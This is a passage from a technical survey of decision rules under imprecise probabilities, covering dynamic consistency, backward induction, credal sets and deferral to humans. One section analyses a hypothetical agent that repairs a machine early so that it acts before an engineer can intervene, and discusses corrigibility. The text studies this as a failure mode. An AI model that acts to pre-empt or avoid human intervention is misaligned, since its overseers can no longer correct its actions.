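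Let x be the probability of the fault if the sensor lights up. The two readings are equally likely and the overall probability of the fault is 0.7, so its probability if the sensor stays dark is 1.4 − x. Neither probability can exceed 1, so x lies between 0.4 and 1.

| Plan | Expected utility | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Repair now | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Wait, then repair either way | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wait, then repair only if lit | 0.25 + 0.5x | 0.45 to 0.75 |
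| Wait, then repair only if dark | 0.95 − 0.5x | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| Wait, then defer either way | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under Gamma-maximin, the best plan is to wait for the reading and then repair the machine whatever the result. But after either reading, the probability of the fault could be as low as 0.4, so deferring becomes the Gamma-maximin choice. A sophisticated chooser foresees this, expects only 0.50 from waiting, and repairs the machine at once. It ends up 0.05 worse off than if it had followed the best plan, whether or not the fault is present.

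Maximality and E-admissibility can also give different results in the two forms. At the start, both rules permit all three plans that involve waiting and repairing after at least one reading. After either reading, both rules permit the agent to repair or defer. An agent that decides one step at a time may therefore defer whichever reading it gets. Each deferral is permitted, but together they make up the last plan in the table, which is worth 0.20 less than repairing either way. A list of permitted actions at each node cannot express the condition that the agent may defer after one reading only if it would have repaired after the other.

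A sophisticated chooser that follows maximality must consider every later choice its rule permits. Bradley and Steele therefore propose that one option rules out another only if, under every distribution, its worst permitted continuation is better than the other's best. Waiting could lead to a plan worth only 0.50, so the agent may repair now, even though that is worse than waiting and then repairing. Seidenfeld similarly treats a node with several permitted options as a chance node about which the agent knows nothing, according to Huntley and Troffaes.

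### Why full consistency leads back to expected utility

In 1988, Hammond showed that an agent whose choices are consistent across all decision trees must rank its options completely and satisfy independence. The philosopher Edward McClennen later gave a closely related argument. Between them, their assumptions amount to three conditions:

- Consequentialism: only the available plans and their outcomes matter, so two trees that offer the same prospects should lead to the same ones being chosen.
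- Dynamic consistency: when the agent reaches a node, the plans it considers best there are exactly the remaining parts of the plans it considered best at the start.
- Separability: what is best at a node does not depend on the rest of the tree.

Suppose a decision tree lets the agent take option X or move on to a choice between Y and Z. If moving on is part of some best plan, the agent must permit the same options at the later choice as it permits from Y and Z when X is also available. Only a rule that ranks all options meets this requirement in every tree. Maximality fails if X is repair A with a new part, Y is repair B, and Z is repair A with a worn part that makes it slightly less valuable. With p between 0.25 and 0.75, maximality excludes the worn part when the new part is available, but permits it when the only alternative is repair B.

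The derivation of independence uses trees in which a coin toss precedes the choice. If the coin lands heads, the agent chooses between Y and Z, and if it lands tails, it gets X. Separability implies that the choice after heads cannot depend on X. The other two conditions require the agent to have the same preference when it compares the complete plans at the start. Mixing Y and Z with the same X therefore cannot change which one it prefers.

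Continuity requires that if option A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse. A complete ranking that satisfies independence and continuity is equivalent to maximising expected utility under a single distribution. None of the four rules for credal sets both produces a complete ranking and satisfies independence, so each must break one of Hammond's conditions in some decision tree.

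The condition that fails also depends on the kind of chooser. In the sensor problem with Gamma-maximin, a myopic chooser waits, planning to repair after the reading, but then defers, which violates dynamic consistency. A sophisticated chooser violates consequentialism because it repairs now, although it would choose to wait and then repair if it could commit to any of the same five plans at the start. A resolute chooser violates separability because it repairs after the reading but would defer if it faced that choice in isolation.

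Huntley and Troffaes consider this kind of consistency desirable and advise thinking carefully before abandoning it. But separability is easy to doubt in the sensor problem. Repairing after a lit sensor looks risky on its own because the fault might be less likely than usual. If so, the fault is more likely than usual after a dark sensor, and the two risks cancel in a plan to repair either way. Separability requires the agent to ignore this cancellation.

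### Giving up the ranking or giving up independence

If an agent cannot satisfy both ordering and independence, it matters which one it gives up. In *Decision theory without 'independence' or without 'ordering'* (1988), Seidenfeld compared the two choices and showed that a rule that ranks all options but violates independence is sequentially incoherent. Under such a rule, replacing a later option with one that the agent will then consider equally good can change what it prefers at the start.

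Gamma-maximin illustrates the problem. When the probability of the fault is between 0.25 and 0.75, the rule treats each repair, A or B, as exactly as good as a sure 0.25. As before, the agent prefers tossing a fair coin to choose the repair, which is worth 0.5, to a sure 0.4. Now suppose the agent will get a sure 0.25 instead of the repair, whichever way the coin lands. After the toss, the agent will be indifferent between the two. Before the toss, however, this substitution reduces the value of tossing from 0.5 to 0.25, so the agent prefers the sure 0.4.

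This cannot happen under E-admissibility, where two options count as equally good only if they have the same expected utility under every distribution in the credal set. Replacing one with the other then doesn't change any plan's expected utility under any distribution, so the agent permits the same plans. E-admissibility is coherent in this sense, and the same argument applies to maximality.

This coherence is limited to options that are equally good and does not extend to options that the agent merely permits. In the sensor problem, E-admissibility permits both repairing and deferring after each reading, but replacing one with the other after both readings turns a permitted plan into a forbidden one. The result also does not, in general, prevent an agent from missing the sure gain in Elga's bets.

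### Backward induction under each rule

Listing every plan soon becomes impractical. If each path through a tree has at least n choice nodes with two or more options, there are at least 2ⁿ plans. An agent with a single distribution can use backward induction instead. It finds the best option at each final choice node, replaces the node with that option's expected utility, and works back to the start.

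With a credal set, one number usually can't represent a node, so the agent can keep every plan that its rule permits from that node onwards. At earlier nodes it combines these plans and applies the rule again. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* proves that under maximality and E-admissibility, this method yields exactly the plans that the rule would permit if applied to all plans at once. Gert de Cooman and Matthias Troffaes obtained a similar result in 2005 for systems with predictable behaviour but unpredictable payoffs.

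The main step in the proof for maximality assumes that, after some event F, option b is better than option a under every distribution. Switching from a to b after F, and leaving the rest of the plan unchanged, then yields a gain under each distribution P of P(F) times the advantage of b over a after F. If P(F) is always positive, the gain is too, so no plan that uses a after F can be maximal, and backward induction can safely discard a. For E-admissibility, the same argument applies to one distribution at a time.

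The argument holds only if F has positive probability. If F has probability zero, a bad choice after F does not reduce a plan's expected utility, so the full list may include plans that backward induction would discard. This also happens with a single distribution, so the problem is not specific to credal sets.

In the sensor problem, the agent first keeps both repairing and deferring as options after each reading, which gives four plans that begin with waiting. Maximality discards the plan to defer whatever the reading, then discards repairing now, leaving the three permitted plans.

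In a larger example, an oil prospector loses 7 by drilling a poor site and gains 5 or 20 by drilling a better one. Testing the site first costs 1. After the worst test result, drilling has an expected value between −0.961 and 1.151, so drilling and stopping are both maximal. At the start, however, the only maximal plan is to drill without testing. The worst result has a probability of at most 0.222, so stopping after it saves at most about 0.21 in expectation, much less than the test costs. There are ten plans in total, but backward induction never has to compare more than three at once.

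Imprecision often leaves more than one plan acceptable. In another example, a walker can buy a newspaper whose forecast will help her decide whether to take a waterproof. With a single distribution, the forecast is worth buying at any price up to 1.2. If there is a 10% chance that some unknown distribution applies instead, then under maximality she must buy the newspaper below 0.58 and must not buy it above 1.58. Between these prices, she may either buy it and follow the forecast or decide without it.

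Gamma-maximin fails more seriously. In the sensor problem, backward induction returns only the plan to repair now, which is worse in every outcome than waiting and then repairing. Backward induction can therefore miss every plan that is best under Gamma-maximin at the start.

Interval dominance fails because it violates independence. Let p again be between 0.25 and 0.75, and suppose a fair coin is tossed. After heads, the agent chooses between a sure 1 and an option worth 1.5 + 2p, which ranges from 2 to 3. After tails, it gets something worth 4p. Backward induction rules out the sure 1, because the other option is worth at least 2. But before the toss, the plan to take the sure 1 is worth between 1 and 2, and the plan to take the other option is worth between 1.5 and 3. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance permits both plans at the start.

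This failure does little harm, because the plan that backward induction discards is worse by at least 0.5 at every p. More generally, backward induction with interval dominance returns only plans that the rule permits and keeps every maximal plan, so it can serve as a first filter in trees as well as in single choices.

### Algorithms for larger trees

*Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees* (Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos, 2005) gives an algorithm that works for all four rules. It visits the choice nodes from last to first and keeps a list of permitted plans at each. When a chance event leads to several choice nodes, it forms every combination of their plans, so three nodes with two permitted plans each produce eight combinations. The algorithm then applies the chosen rule and passes the surviving plans back.

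Calculating a plan's lower expectation is the hardest part. The probability of a path through the tree is the product of the probabilities along it, such as the probability of a sensor reading times the probability of the fault given that reading. If both are uncertain, the agent has to minimise a sum of products, which is much harder than solving a linear program.

Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, found a way around this when the limits on the probabilities at one chance node do not depend on the probabilities at any other. Their program treats the joint probabilities of events as its unknowns. If the probability of F given C is between 0.2 and 0.4, for example, then

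0.2 × P(C) ≤ P(F and C) ≤ 0.4 × P(C),

which is linear. In their tests, this version was fast for trees with up to ten different events, while the original formulation took minutes with five and often failed to converge. The linear version has its own limit, because the number of unknowns doubles with each event. If every chance node concerns a different event, a binary tree with five levels of them has 31 events and over two billion unknowns. For such cases, Kikuti and colleagues suggest a technique called column generation, which works with a small part of the program at a time.

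With separate limits, it is enough under Gamma-maximin and interval dominance to pass back the range of expected utility from each later choice node. Ranges are not enough for maximality and E-admissibility, even with separate limits, because these rules compare plans under the same distribution.

| Rule | Result of backward induction | Are ranges enough if limits are separate? |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | A plan that may be worse than another in every outcome | Yes |
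| Interval dominance | Some permitted plans, including every maximal one | Yes |
| Maximality | Every permitted plan and no others | No |
| E-admissibility | Every permitted plan and no others | No |

Setting the limits separately at each chance node can also discard the knowledge that the nodes share one probability. Kikuti and colleagues compared the two cases on a version of Seidenfeld's problem with the coin and the two bets, which has 12 plans. E-admissibility permits three plans if the fault has the same unknown probability throughout the tree, but 11 if each chance node has its own probability from 0.25 to 0.75.

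### Making Gamma-maximin consistent with a rectangular set

A similar separation can make Gamma-maximin consistent over time. A credal set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by taking the probabilities of the observations from one distribution in the set and the probabilities after each observation from any others. Adding all such combinations to a set gives what Grünwald and Halpern call its hull.

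In one of their examples, the set contains two distributions. Under both, a signal is 0 or 1 with equal probability and is independent of a second quantity. That quantity is 0 with probability 2/3 under one distribution and 1/3 under the other. The hull also contains a distribution under which the probability that the quantity is 0 is 2/3 after one signal and 1/3 after the other. Under this distribution the signal is informative, although the agent was initially certain that it was not.

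The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that an agent using Gamma-maximin is dynamically consistent if its credal set is rectangular and every distribution gives each observation a positive probability. They also proved a converse, that an agent with dynamically consistent preferences of this kind can be represented as using Gamma-maximin with a rectangular set. Grünwald and Halpern proved that, with a rectangular set, any plan that is optimal when the agent decides after its observation is also optimal beforehand. The reverse is also true if every observation has positive probability under every distribution.

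In the sensor problem, the hull lets the probability of the fault after each reading vary from 0.4 to 1, independently of its value after the other reading. The overall probability can now also lie anywhere in that range. The lower expectation is 0.35 for repairing now, 0.40 for waiting and repairing whatever the reading, and still 0.50 for deferring whatever the reading. The agent therefore plans to wait and defer, and it still prefers to defer after the reading.

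The agent has become consistent by discarding its records, which give an overall probability of 0.7. It gets 0.50 when it could have had 0.70. A developer who wants an agent to consult people might welcome the result, but not the reason for it. The agent loses nothing from rectangularity if its evidence already comes in this form, for instance if engineers have measured the fault rate separately for each sensor reading and have no overall figure.

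Rectangularity is also not always necessary. Suppose one distribution makes an outcome certain, another makes it impossible, and a coin toss is irrelevant to the outcome under both. Seeing the coin then creates no conflict, even though the set is not rectangular. Grünwald and Halpern show that the best initial plan ignores an observation if, for every overall probability of the outcome that the agent considers possible, the set contains a distribution in which the observation is irrelevant. The sensor problem meets this condition at x = 0.7, so the best plan is to repair either way.

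The same difficulty arises in Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential decisions in reinforcement learning. When the transition probabilities are known, an agent can calculate each state's value from the values of the states that may follow it. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies when a similar principle holds for uncertain transition probabilities.

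### The infra-Bayesian update

Another way to make Gamma-maximin consistent is to change how the agent updates. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, is a theory for agents whose environment is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. It uses Gamma-maximin, but its update keeps track of what the agent's plan would have earned if the observation had been different.

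Ordinary conditioning on an observation F keeps only the probabilities after F. The infra-Bayesian update also keeps, for each distribution P, the original weight of F and the expected payoff from the cases in which F did not occur. Apart from rescaling, the agent then chooses the option a that maximises

min over P of [P(F) × E(a | F) + P(not F) × E(plan | not F)].

Suppose the agent planned to repair whatever the sensor showed, and the sensor then lights up. Repairing now scores 0.5x + 0.5 × (1.4 − x) = 0.70 for every x. Deferring scores 0.25 + 0.5 × (1.4 − x), which falls to 0.45 when x is 1. The agent therefore repairs, as it planned. Under ordinary conditioning it would have deferred, because repairing would have scored 0.40 and deferring 0.50.

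The update helps the agent keep to a good plan but not choose one. If the agent had planned to defer after a dark reading, the payoff from that case would be fixed at 0.25. After a lit reading, repairing would then score as little as 0.45 and deferring would score 0.50, so the agent would defer. Deferring after both readings is therefore also a stable plan, even though it is worth 0.20 less than the good one. To avoid this, the agent has to choose its whole plan at the start.

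This approach keeps the 70% figure that a rectangular set would lose, but it gives up separability, so the agent's choice after a lit sensor depends on what it would have done after a dark one. To check whether a repair was justified, an inspector would need to know the part of the plan that the agent never carried out.

### Would a rule recommend itself?

All these arguments concern particular trees, and a rule that does badly in one might do well in most others. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, raises this objection to money pumps and similar arguments. Weighing a rule's good performance in some problems against its bad performance in others itself requires a decision rule. He therefore asks whether a rule would permit an agent to choose that same rule for its future decisions. He argues that a rule that fails this test cannot be correct, because it could never be irrational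 for an ideal agent to use the correct theory of rationality. Passing the test does not show that a rule is correct, since a rule that permits everything would also pass.

Expected utility passes because in each problem it picks an option with the highest expected utility under the agent's distribution, so no other rule can have a higher expected utility over all the problems the agent might face. In the paper's second draft, from February 2023, Pettigrew reports that E-admissibility and maximality both fail. The midpoint rule, one of the strict rules that Elga criticised, is the only rule for credal sets he considers that passes for every range of probabilities.

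A small example shows why the other rules can fail. Let p be between 0.25 and 0.75, and suppose the agent expects to be offered a ticket. The ticket is equally likely to be one that pays 1 if the fault is present or one that pays 1 if it is absent, and every price from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under the midpoint rule, the agent buys at any price below 0.50, and its expected gain is 0.125 at every p. Under Gamma-maximin, it buys only below 0.25, and its expected gain is about 0.094 at every p. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility require buying below 0.25, forbid it above 0.75 and permit either choice in between. If the agent tosses a fair coin when either is permitted, its expected gain is again about 0.094. By the standards of any of these four rules, the agent should therefore plan to use the midpoint rule.

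The result depends on which problems the agent expects. If every ticket pays only when the fault is present, Gamma-maximin does recommend itself. At p = 0.25 it gains about 0.03, while the midpoint rule gains nothing. An agent with too little evidence to settle on one probability for the fault may also have trouble settling on one distribution over its future problems.

The test also seems less damaging to an agent that can ask for help. Suppose the agent can ask an engineer who knows whether the fault is present, and asking lowers its utility by 0.10. If it asks whenever maximality leaves the choice open, its policy is worth about 0.169 in the original example. An agent that uses the midpoint probability and asks whenever asking has the highest expected utility gets 0.170. Most of the gap between the rules came from tossing a coin when undecided. Maximality still fails the test, but a developer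 could reasonably ignore a difference of 0.001.

### Keeping to a plan when humans may step in

Resolute choice achieves the highest Gamma-maximin value in the sensor problem, but it makes the agent harder to supervise. After the reading, the agent carries out the repair even though its rule, applied at that moment, favours asking the engineer. Kikuti and colleagues note that a resolute agent's choices do not reveal well-defined preferences at each step. A supervisor who sees the agent repair the machine might wrongly conclude that it considers the repair safer than asking.

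The plan's value also depends on whether the agent can complete it. Repairing after either reading is worth exactly 0.70 only because the risks after the two readings cancel. If the engineer always takes over when the sensor stays dark, the agent can repair only when it is lit, and that plan could be worth as little as 0.45. An agent that expects this will repair now, for 0.65, before she can step in. Her intervention lowers the plan's score by 0.25 under Gamma-maximin, but would lower its value by only 0.10 if the agent were certain that x is 0.7, so the Gamma-maximin agent has a stronger reason to prevent it.

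This applies when the engineer steps in regardless of what she knows about the machine. If she intervenes only when she can see that the fault is absent, she makes the plan more valuable, as in the off-switch game. A developer should therefore tell the agent how people decide when to interrupt, because an agent that treats interruptions as arbitrary will prefer to avoid even the useful ones.

A plan only covers events that somebody included in the tree. If the engineer discovers that the 70% figure is wrong, a plan based on that figure may have no instruction for what to do next. Adding a branch for every possible correction is rarely practical. Kikuti and colleagues give an example in which a decision with two options depends on 16 possible situations, which allows 2¹⁶ = 65,536 policies for that decision alone.

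Huntley and Troffaes suggest that a complete plan may be acceptable only when the agent cannot change its mind, for example because it has told others in advance what to do. An AI agent that people can correct is in almost the opposite position. A more practical policy is for the agent to reopen its plan when a human instructs it to, but not when it has second thoughts of its own. The agent can still lose value under this policy. If someone tells it to reconsider after every sensor reading, and it then applies Gamma-maximin afresh, it will defer each time and get 0.50 instead of 0.70. It would lose less if the person gave it a specific instruction or a corrected figure and otherwise left the plan in place.

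## Learning a credal set from data

All four decision rules start from a credal set, such as the maintenance agent's range of 0.25 to 0.75 for the probability of a fault. An agent has to learn this set from data, and its width largely determines how often the agent defers. Different methods can produce very different ranges from the same data. Ranges are also harder to score than single probabilities, because no scoring rule guarantees that an agent does best by reporting its range honestly.

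### Ensembles and interval-valued outputs

A common way to build a credal set is to train several models and use the range of their predictions. If ten networks give fault probabilities from 0.3 to 0.6, the agent uses that interval. The networks can differ in more than their random starting points. Löhr and colleagues compare their own method with several of these ensembles, including one whose ten networks start from different prior assumptions about their weights and another that trains each network on a different share of the examples with the highest losses.

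With three or more classes, the developer also has to decide what to keep from the ensemble. Suppose a machine has one of three faults. One model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and another gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The first two faults are equally likely under both models and under every weighted average of the two. If the agent stores only a range for each fault, its credal set also contains 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which makes the second fault twice as likely as the first. If the first repair is slightly cheaper than the second, maximality rules out the second repair when the credal set contains only the two models and their averages, but permits it when the set is built from the ranges.

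A single network can also output a range of probabilities directly. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) describes a random-set network, which assigns probability to sets of classes as well as to single classes. If it gives 0.5 to "fault A", 0.2 to "fault B" and 0.3 to "A or B", the probability of fault A is between 0.5 and 0.8. Ten classes have 1,013 combinations of two or more, so the network uses only a small selection of them, such as 20.

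The main weakness of ensembles is that models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. Löhr and colleagues trained ten networks to classify blood cells and then showed them retinal images. The ensemble's uncertainty score was higher for a familiar blood cell than for an unfamiliar retina in about 91% of comparisons. An agent that used this score to decide when to ask would have asked about the wrong images.

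### Sets with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction sets the width by checking a model on data not used in training. Suppose the maintenance agent has records of 99 other machines with known faults. For each one, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the actual fault. The 90th smallest score becomes the cutoff. For a new machine, the agent keeps every fault that scores at or below the cutoff. If the new machine comes from the same source as the other 99, there is at least a 90% probability that the kept faults include the actual one. This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model leads to larger sets.

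This procedure gives a set of faults, which the agent can convert into a set of distributions by keeping every distribution that gives those faults a total probability of at least 90%. With only two possibilities, the result is crude. The probability of fault E is between 0.9 and 1 if it alone remains, and between 0 and 1 if both possibilities remain. An agent using Gamma-maximin would then defer on every machine if deferring were worth more than 0.9. Finer ranges are possible if the records contain a distribution for each case, such as the votes of many annotators.

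The guarantee is also an average over all machines. Coverage could be only 45% on the rarest tenth of machines and 95% on the rest, and still average 90%. This gap is serious for an agent that should ask for help with rare machines.

### Keeping every model that explains the data

A model's relative likelihood is the probability of the observed data under that model divided by their probability under the best-fitting model. The agent keeps every model whose relative likelihood is at least some level α. Suppose a car has crossed a stretch of road eight times without crashing. The best single estimate of the crash probability is 0. If the crash probability is p, eight safe crossings have probability (1 − p)⁸, so with α = 0.15 the agent keeps every p up to 0.21. The upper limit is 0.85 after one safe crossing and 0.09 after twenty, while the best estimate stays at 0.

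Nobody can check every possible neural network in this way. Löhr and colleagues therefore apply the idea locally, to the probabilities for one new case:

- A trained network turns every training example into a list of numbers, so that similar examples lie close together.
- Each of the 200 training examples nearest to the new case gets a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how close it is.
- The weights for each class add up to that class's evidence, eₖ. The total evidence is e, and the local estimate of each class's probability is p̂ₖ = eₖ / e.

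The relative likelihood of a candidate distribution p is the product of (pₖ / p̂ₖ) raised to the power eₖ, over all classes. Its logarithm is −e × KL(p̂, p), where KL(p̂, p) = Σ p̂ₖ log(p̂ₖ / pₖ) measures how badly p fits the local estimate. The agent therefore keeps every p that satisfies

KL(p̂, p) ≤ log(1/α) / e.

With two classes and a local estimate of 0.5, this gives the following ranges:

| Nearby evidence | Range if α = 0.15 | Range if α = 0.95 |
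|---|---|---|
| 2 examples | 0.04 to 0.96 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| 20 examples | 0.29 to 0.71 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| 200 examples | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.51 |

For a single unknown probability and many independent observations, Wilks' theorem implies that α = 0.15 gives roughly a 95% confidence interval, while α = 0.95 gives only about a 25% one. Raising α from 0.15 to 0.95 therefore narrows the range as much as having about 37 times as much evidence. Löhr and colleagues use 0.15 in a driving task and 0.95 in most of their other tests. A high α can work well for spotting unfamiliar images, because only the relative widths matter there, but the resulting range may be much too narrow for deciding whether to act.

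### How the width changes deferral

For the maintenance agent with α = 0.15 and 20 nearby examples, Gamma-maximin requires deferral when asking the engineer is worth more than 0.29, and the other three rules require it when asking is worth more than 0.71. With 200 examples, these thresholds become 0.43 and 0.57. The extra data therefore stops a Gamma-maximin agent from asking if asking is worth 0.4. If asking is worth 0.6, the other three rules go from allowing deferral to requiring it.

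α matters most when the agent defers as a fallback, asking whenever its rule permits both repairs. Suppose the local estimate is 0.6 in favour of the fault. The agent asks as long as its range includes 0.5. A developer could describe either setting below as "ask when the evidence is unclear", but with α = 0.15 the agent keeps asking until it has about 95 nearby examples, while with α = 0.95 it stops after three.

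### A rule for the worst losses

A decision rule based on expected utility can accept a risk of severe harm if the harm is unlikely enough. Löhr and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated hospital that can send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending a patient home incurs no loss if they are healthy and a loss of 20 if they have sepsis. Intensive care incurs a loss of 8 for a healthy patient and 2 for one with sepsis. For a patient who must be either healthy or septic, sending them home has the lowest expected loss when the probability of sepsis is below about 31%.

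To guard against such outcomes, Löhr and colleagues minimise the average of the worst losses, such as the worst 10%. This quantity is called conditional value-at-risk. Their rule picks the action a that minimises

max over P in M of E_P[max(loss(a) − v, 0)],

where M is the credal set and v is a threshold below which losses do not count. This is Gamma-maximin applied only to the part of each loss above v. The threshold is the same for every patient, and the method chooses it by trying 100 values on held-out data. If the agent cares about all losses equally, the rule becomes ordinary Gamma-maximin. If it cares only about the very worst, the rule picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

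An agent can use the same rule to choose a forecast instead of an action, but that forecast is not an estimate of the event's probability. If the true probability of an event is 0.8, the rule can produce a forecast of 0.61, because this limits the penalty if the event does not happen. The agent should not reuse such a forecast in a different decision.

The training data in the hospital simulation contained only about six septic patients with unusual symptoms. A standard network that minimised expected cost had an average tail cost of 10.2. The new method reduced this to 6.7 but raised the average cost over all patients from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the same rule to a single estimate or to an ensemble's ranges also reduced the tail cost, but it roughly tripled the average cost because it sent nearly everyone to intensive care. The new method's advantage shrank with more data, and when training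 included 30 of the unusual patients, the ensemble had a slightly lower tail cost (6.36 against 6.49).

The sets also widened on unfamiliar images. The new method gave the retinal images that misled the ensemble a higher uncertainty score than familiar blood cells in 99.5% of comparisons. Its lead over the best rival was much smaller in a standard test with everyday photographs, at 93.1% against 91.8%. When Löhr and colleagues artificially degraded the blood cell images, accuracy fell and the new sets grew substantially, while those of the other methods barely grew. In a similar test on tissue images, the new method's tail losses were as low as its rivals' or lower at every level of damage. These results depend on the network placing unfamiliar cases far from the training examples, which it may not always do.

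In the driving task, a car can take a short route through three hazardous cells of a grid, each with a 10% chance of a crash, or a long safe detour. The short route has the higher average reward, 20.4 against 14, but crashes about 27% of the time. An agent that maximised average reward took the short route and crashed at about that rate. An agent that minimised tail losses using single probability estimates also took it when it had seen too few crossings to record a crash. When the agent minimised tail losses using credal sets instead, it took the detour every time and never crashed. On a larger map, the agent with single estimates still crossed the hazard in 73% of runs after 90 observations of each hazardous cell, while the credal agent again never crashed.

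The detour looked safe partly because the agent had 1,000 observations of every ordinary cell. If it had seen every cell just 20 times without a crash, the worst-case crash probability would be about 91% for the detour's 25 cells and 49% for the short route's seven. Because each cell has its own range, the worst case combines the highest crash probability for every cell, so a longer route can look more dangerous just because it has more uncertain cells. Deferring could look more dangerous for the same reason if asking for help takes many steps that the agent has rarely tried.

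### Language models that decide when to answer

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* builds its credal sets from five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of one fixed language model. The adapters differ in size, learning rate and training sample. An answer's lower probability is the smallest that any adapter gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. The model commits to an answer if that answer's lower probability is above every alternative's upper probability. Otherwise, it returns all the answers that interval dominance does not rule out.

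For multiple-choice questions, the method needs only each adapter's probabilities for the first word or symbol of the answer. Open-ended questions are harder because adapters may give the same answer in different words. The method generates likely answers and groups two together only if every adapter classifies them as having the same meaning. It also adds the total probability of the answers it did not generate to each group's upper probability, which makes the model more cautious.

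The experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, the models committed to an answer on 73% to 91% of questions and were right on 89% to 98% of those. On CoQA, which asks open-ended questions about a passage, they committed on 31% to 48%, with over 90% accuracy. When the passage was replaced with a wrong one, they committed on only 4% to 8%, which is how a developer would want an agent to behave when it lacks the evidence it needs.

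The baselines included the standard model's own confidence, two Bayesian approximations, semantic entropy (which measures how much the meaning varies across sampled answers) and the average of the same five adapters. When each method used Gemma-2-9B and answered only the 80% of CoQA questions on which it was most confident, the credal method was 85.0% accurate, the averaged adapters 84.5% and the standard model 79.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from having five adapters rather than from treating them as a credal set. The credal bounds helped more in detecting wrong passages on another dataset, TriviaQA, where they ranked a corrupted case above an intact one 88% of the time, against 72% for the best baseline. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, the averaged adapters were better at detecting wrong passages.

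As with the new and worn parts, interval dominance can be needlessly cautious here. If one adapter gives answers A and B probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45, and another gives them 0.40 and 0.30, A is more probable under both. The model still does not commit to A, because A's lowest probability, 0.40, is below B's highest, 0.45.

Adding an adapter can only widen the ranges, so a developer could make a model commit less often without changing the evidence. In the CoQA tests, this effect levelled off at about four adapters. The ranges can also be too narrow, because five adapters cover only some of the plausible ways to train the model, and all five share any error in the fixed base model. Agreement among adapters does not mean that a request is safe. Gemma-2-9B committed on 97% of harmful prompts and 38% of harmless ones, because its adapters all refused the harmful ones.

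An alternative rule sets the required confidence according to how bad mistakes are. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −κ and abstaining 0, an agent using Gamma-maximin answers when the lower probability of being right is at least κ / (1 + κ). For κ = 1 this threshold is 0.5, and the original rule leads to the same decision on almost every prompt. If a mistake is nine times as bad as a right answer is good, the threshold is 0.9.

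### Why honest width is hard to train

A network can learn a single probability from data because some scores are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its own probability. The Brier score, for example, penalises a forecast q by (1 − q)² if the event happens and by q² if it does not. If the event has probability p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², which is lowest only when q = p.

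The Brier score does not extend easily to ranges. If the penalty depends on the number in the range closest to the outcome, a forecaster can always report 0 to 1 and incur no penalty. If it depends on the number furthest from the outcome, narrowing the range always helps, so the forecaster should report a single number. A compromise might give three quarters of the weight to the closest number and one quarter to the furthest. A forecaster that knows a coin is fair then does best by reporting a range of 0.25 to 0.75, whose width comes entirely from the weights and not from any lack of evidence.

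Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, showed that no real-valued score for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, proved a version of this result for credal sets. They call a score proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other report under every distribution in the forecaster's set.

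A proper score, under which no forecaster gains by misreporting, is useless for training if forecasters can report ranges of probabilities. Suppose one forecaster has a range of 0.2 to 0.8 and another is certain that the probability is 0.5. For the first to be honest, "0.2 to 0.8" must score at least as well as "0.5" under every probability in its range, including 0.5. For the second to be honest, "0.5" must score at least as well as "0.2 to 0.8" when the probability is 0.5. The two reports must therefore tie at 0.5, so the second forecaster loses nothing by pretending to be unsure. Applying the same argument to the range from 0 to 1 shows that a proper score must give every report the same result.

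In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that the philosopher Jim Joyce holds two incompatible views: that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy, and that rational beliefs can be imprecise.

### What can replace a proper score

One way around the theorem is to score single forecasts and look at which ones a decision rule permits. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that with any ordinary strictly proper score, E-admissibility permits exactly the forecasts in the agent's credal set. If the set has gaps, maximality also permits the forecasts in them. Gamma-maximin with a continuous score permits only one forecast. Under the Brier score, this is the number in the agent's range closest to 0.5, so an agent with a range of 0.6 to 0.8 would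 report 0.6, and agents with ranges of 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.45 to 0.55 would both report 0.5. Scoring a Gamma-maximin agent's forecasts therefore reveals almost nothing about the width of its credal set. Even with the other two rules, an observer needs to see every permitted forecast, not just the one the agent picks.

Singh and colleagues instead involve the person who will use the forecast. In a simple case, this person converts the reported range into one probability by taking a weighted average of its two ends, makes a decision, and pays the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. A forecaster that knew the weights in advance could report only the resulting number. The person therefore picks the weights at random after receiving the report, and tells the forecaster only how likely each choice is. If the forecaster applies the same weights to its own range, its best report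 must give the same average as that range for every choice of weights, which determines both ends.

This penalty can elicit a probability range from a forecaster that already has one, but it can't teach a network how wide its range should be. Training outcomes come from one actual distribution, so a network minimising its average penalty would move both ends of its range to that distribution's probability, shrinking the range to a point. Singh and colleagues leave machine learning applications for future work.

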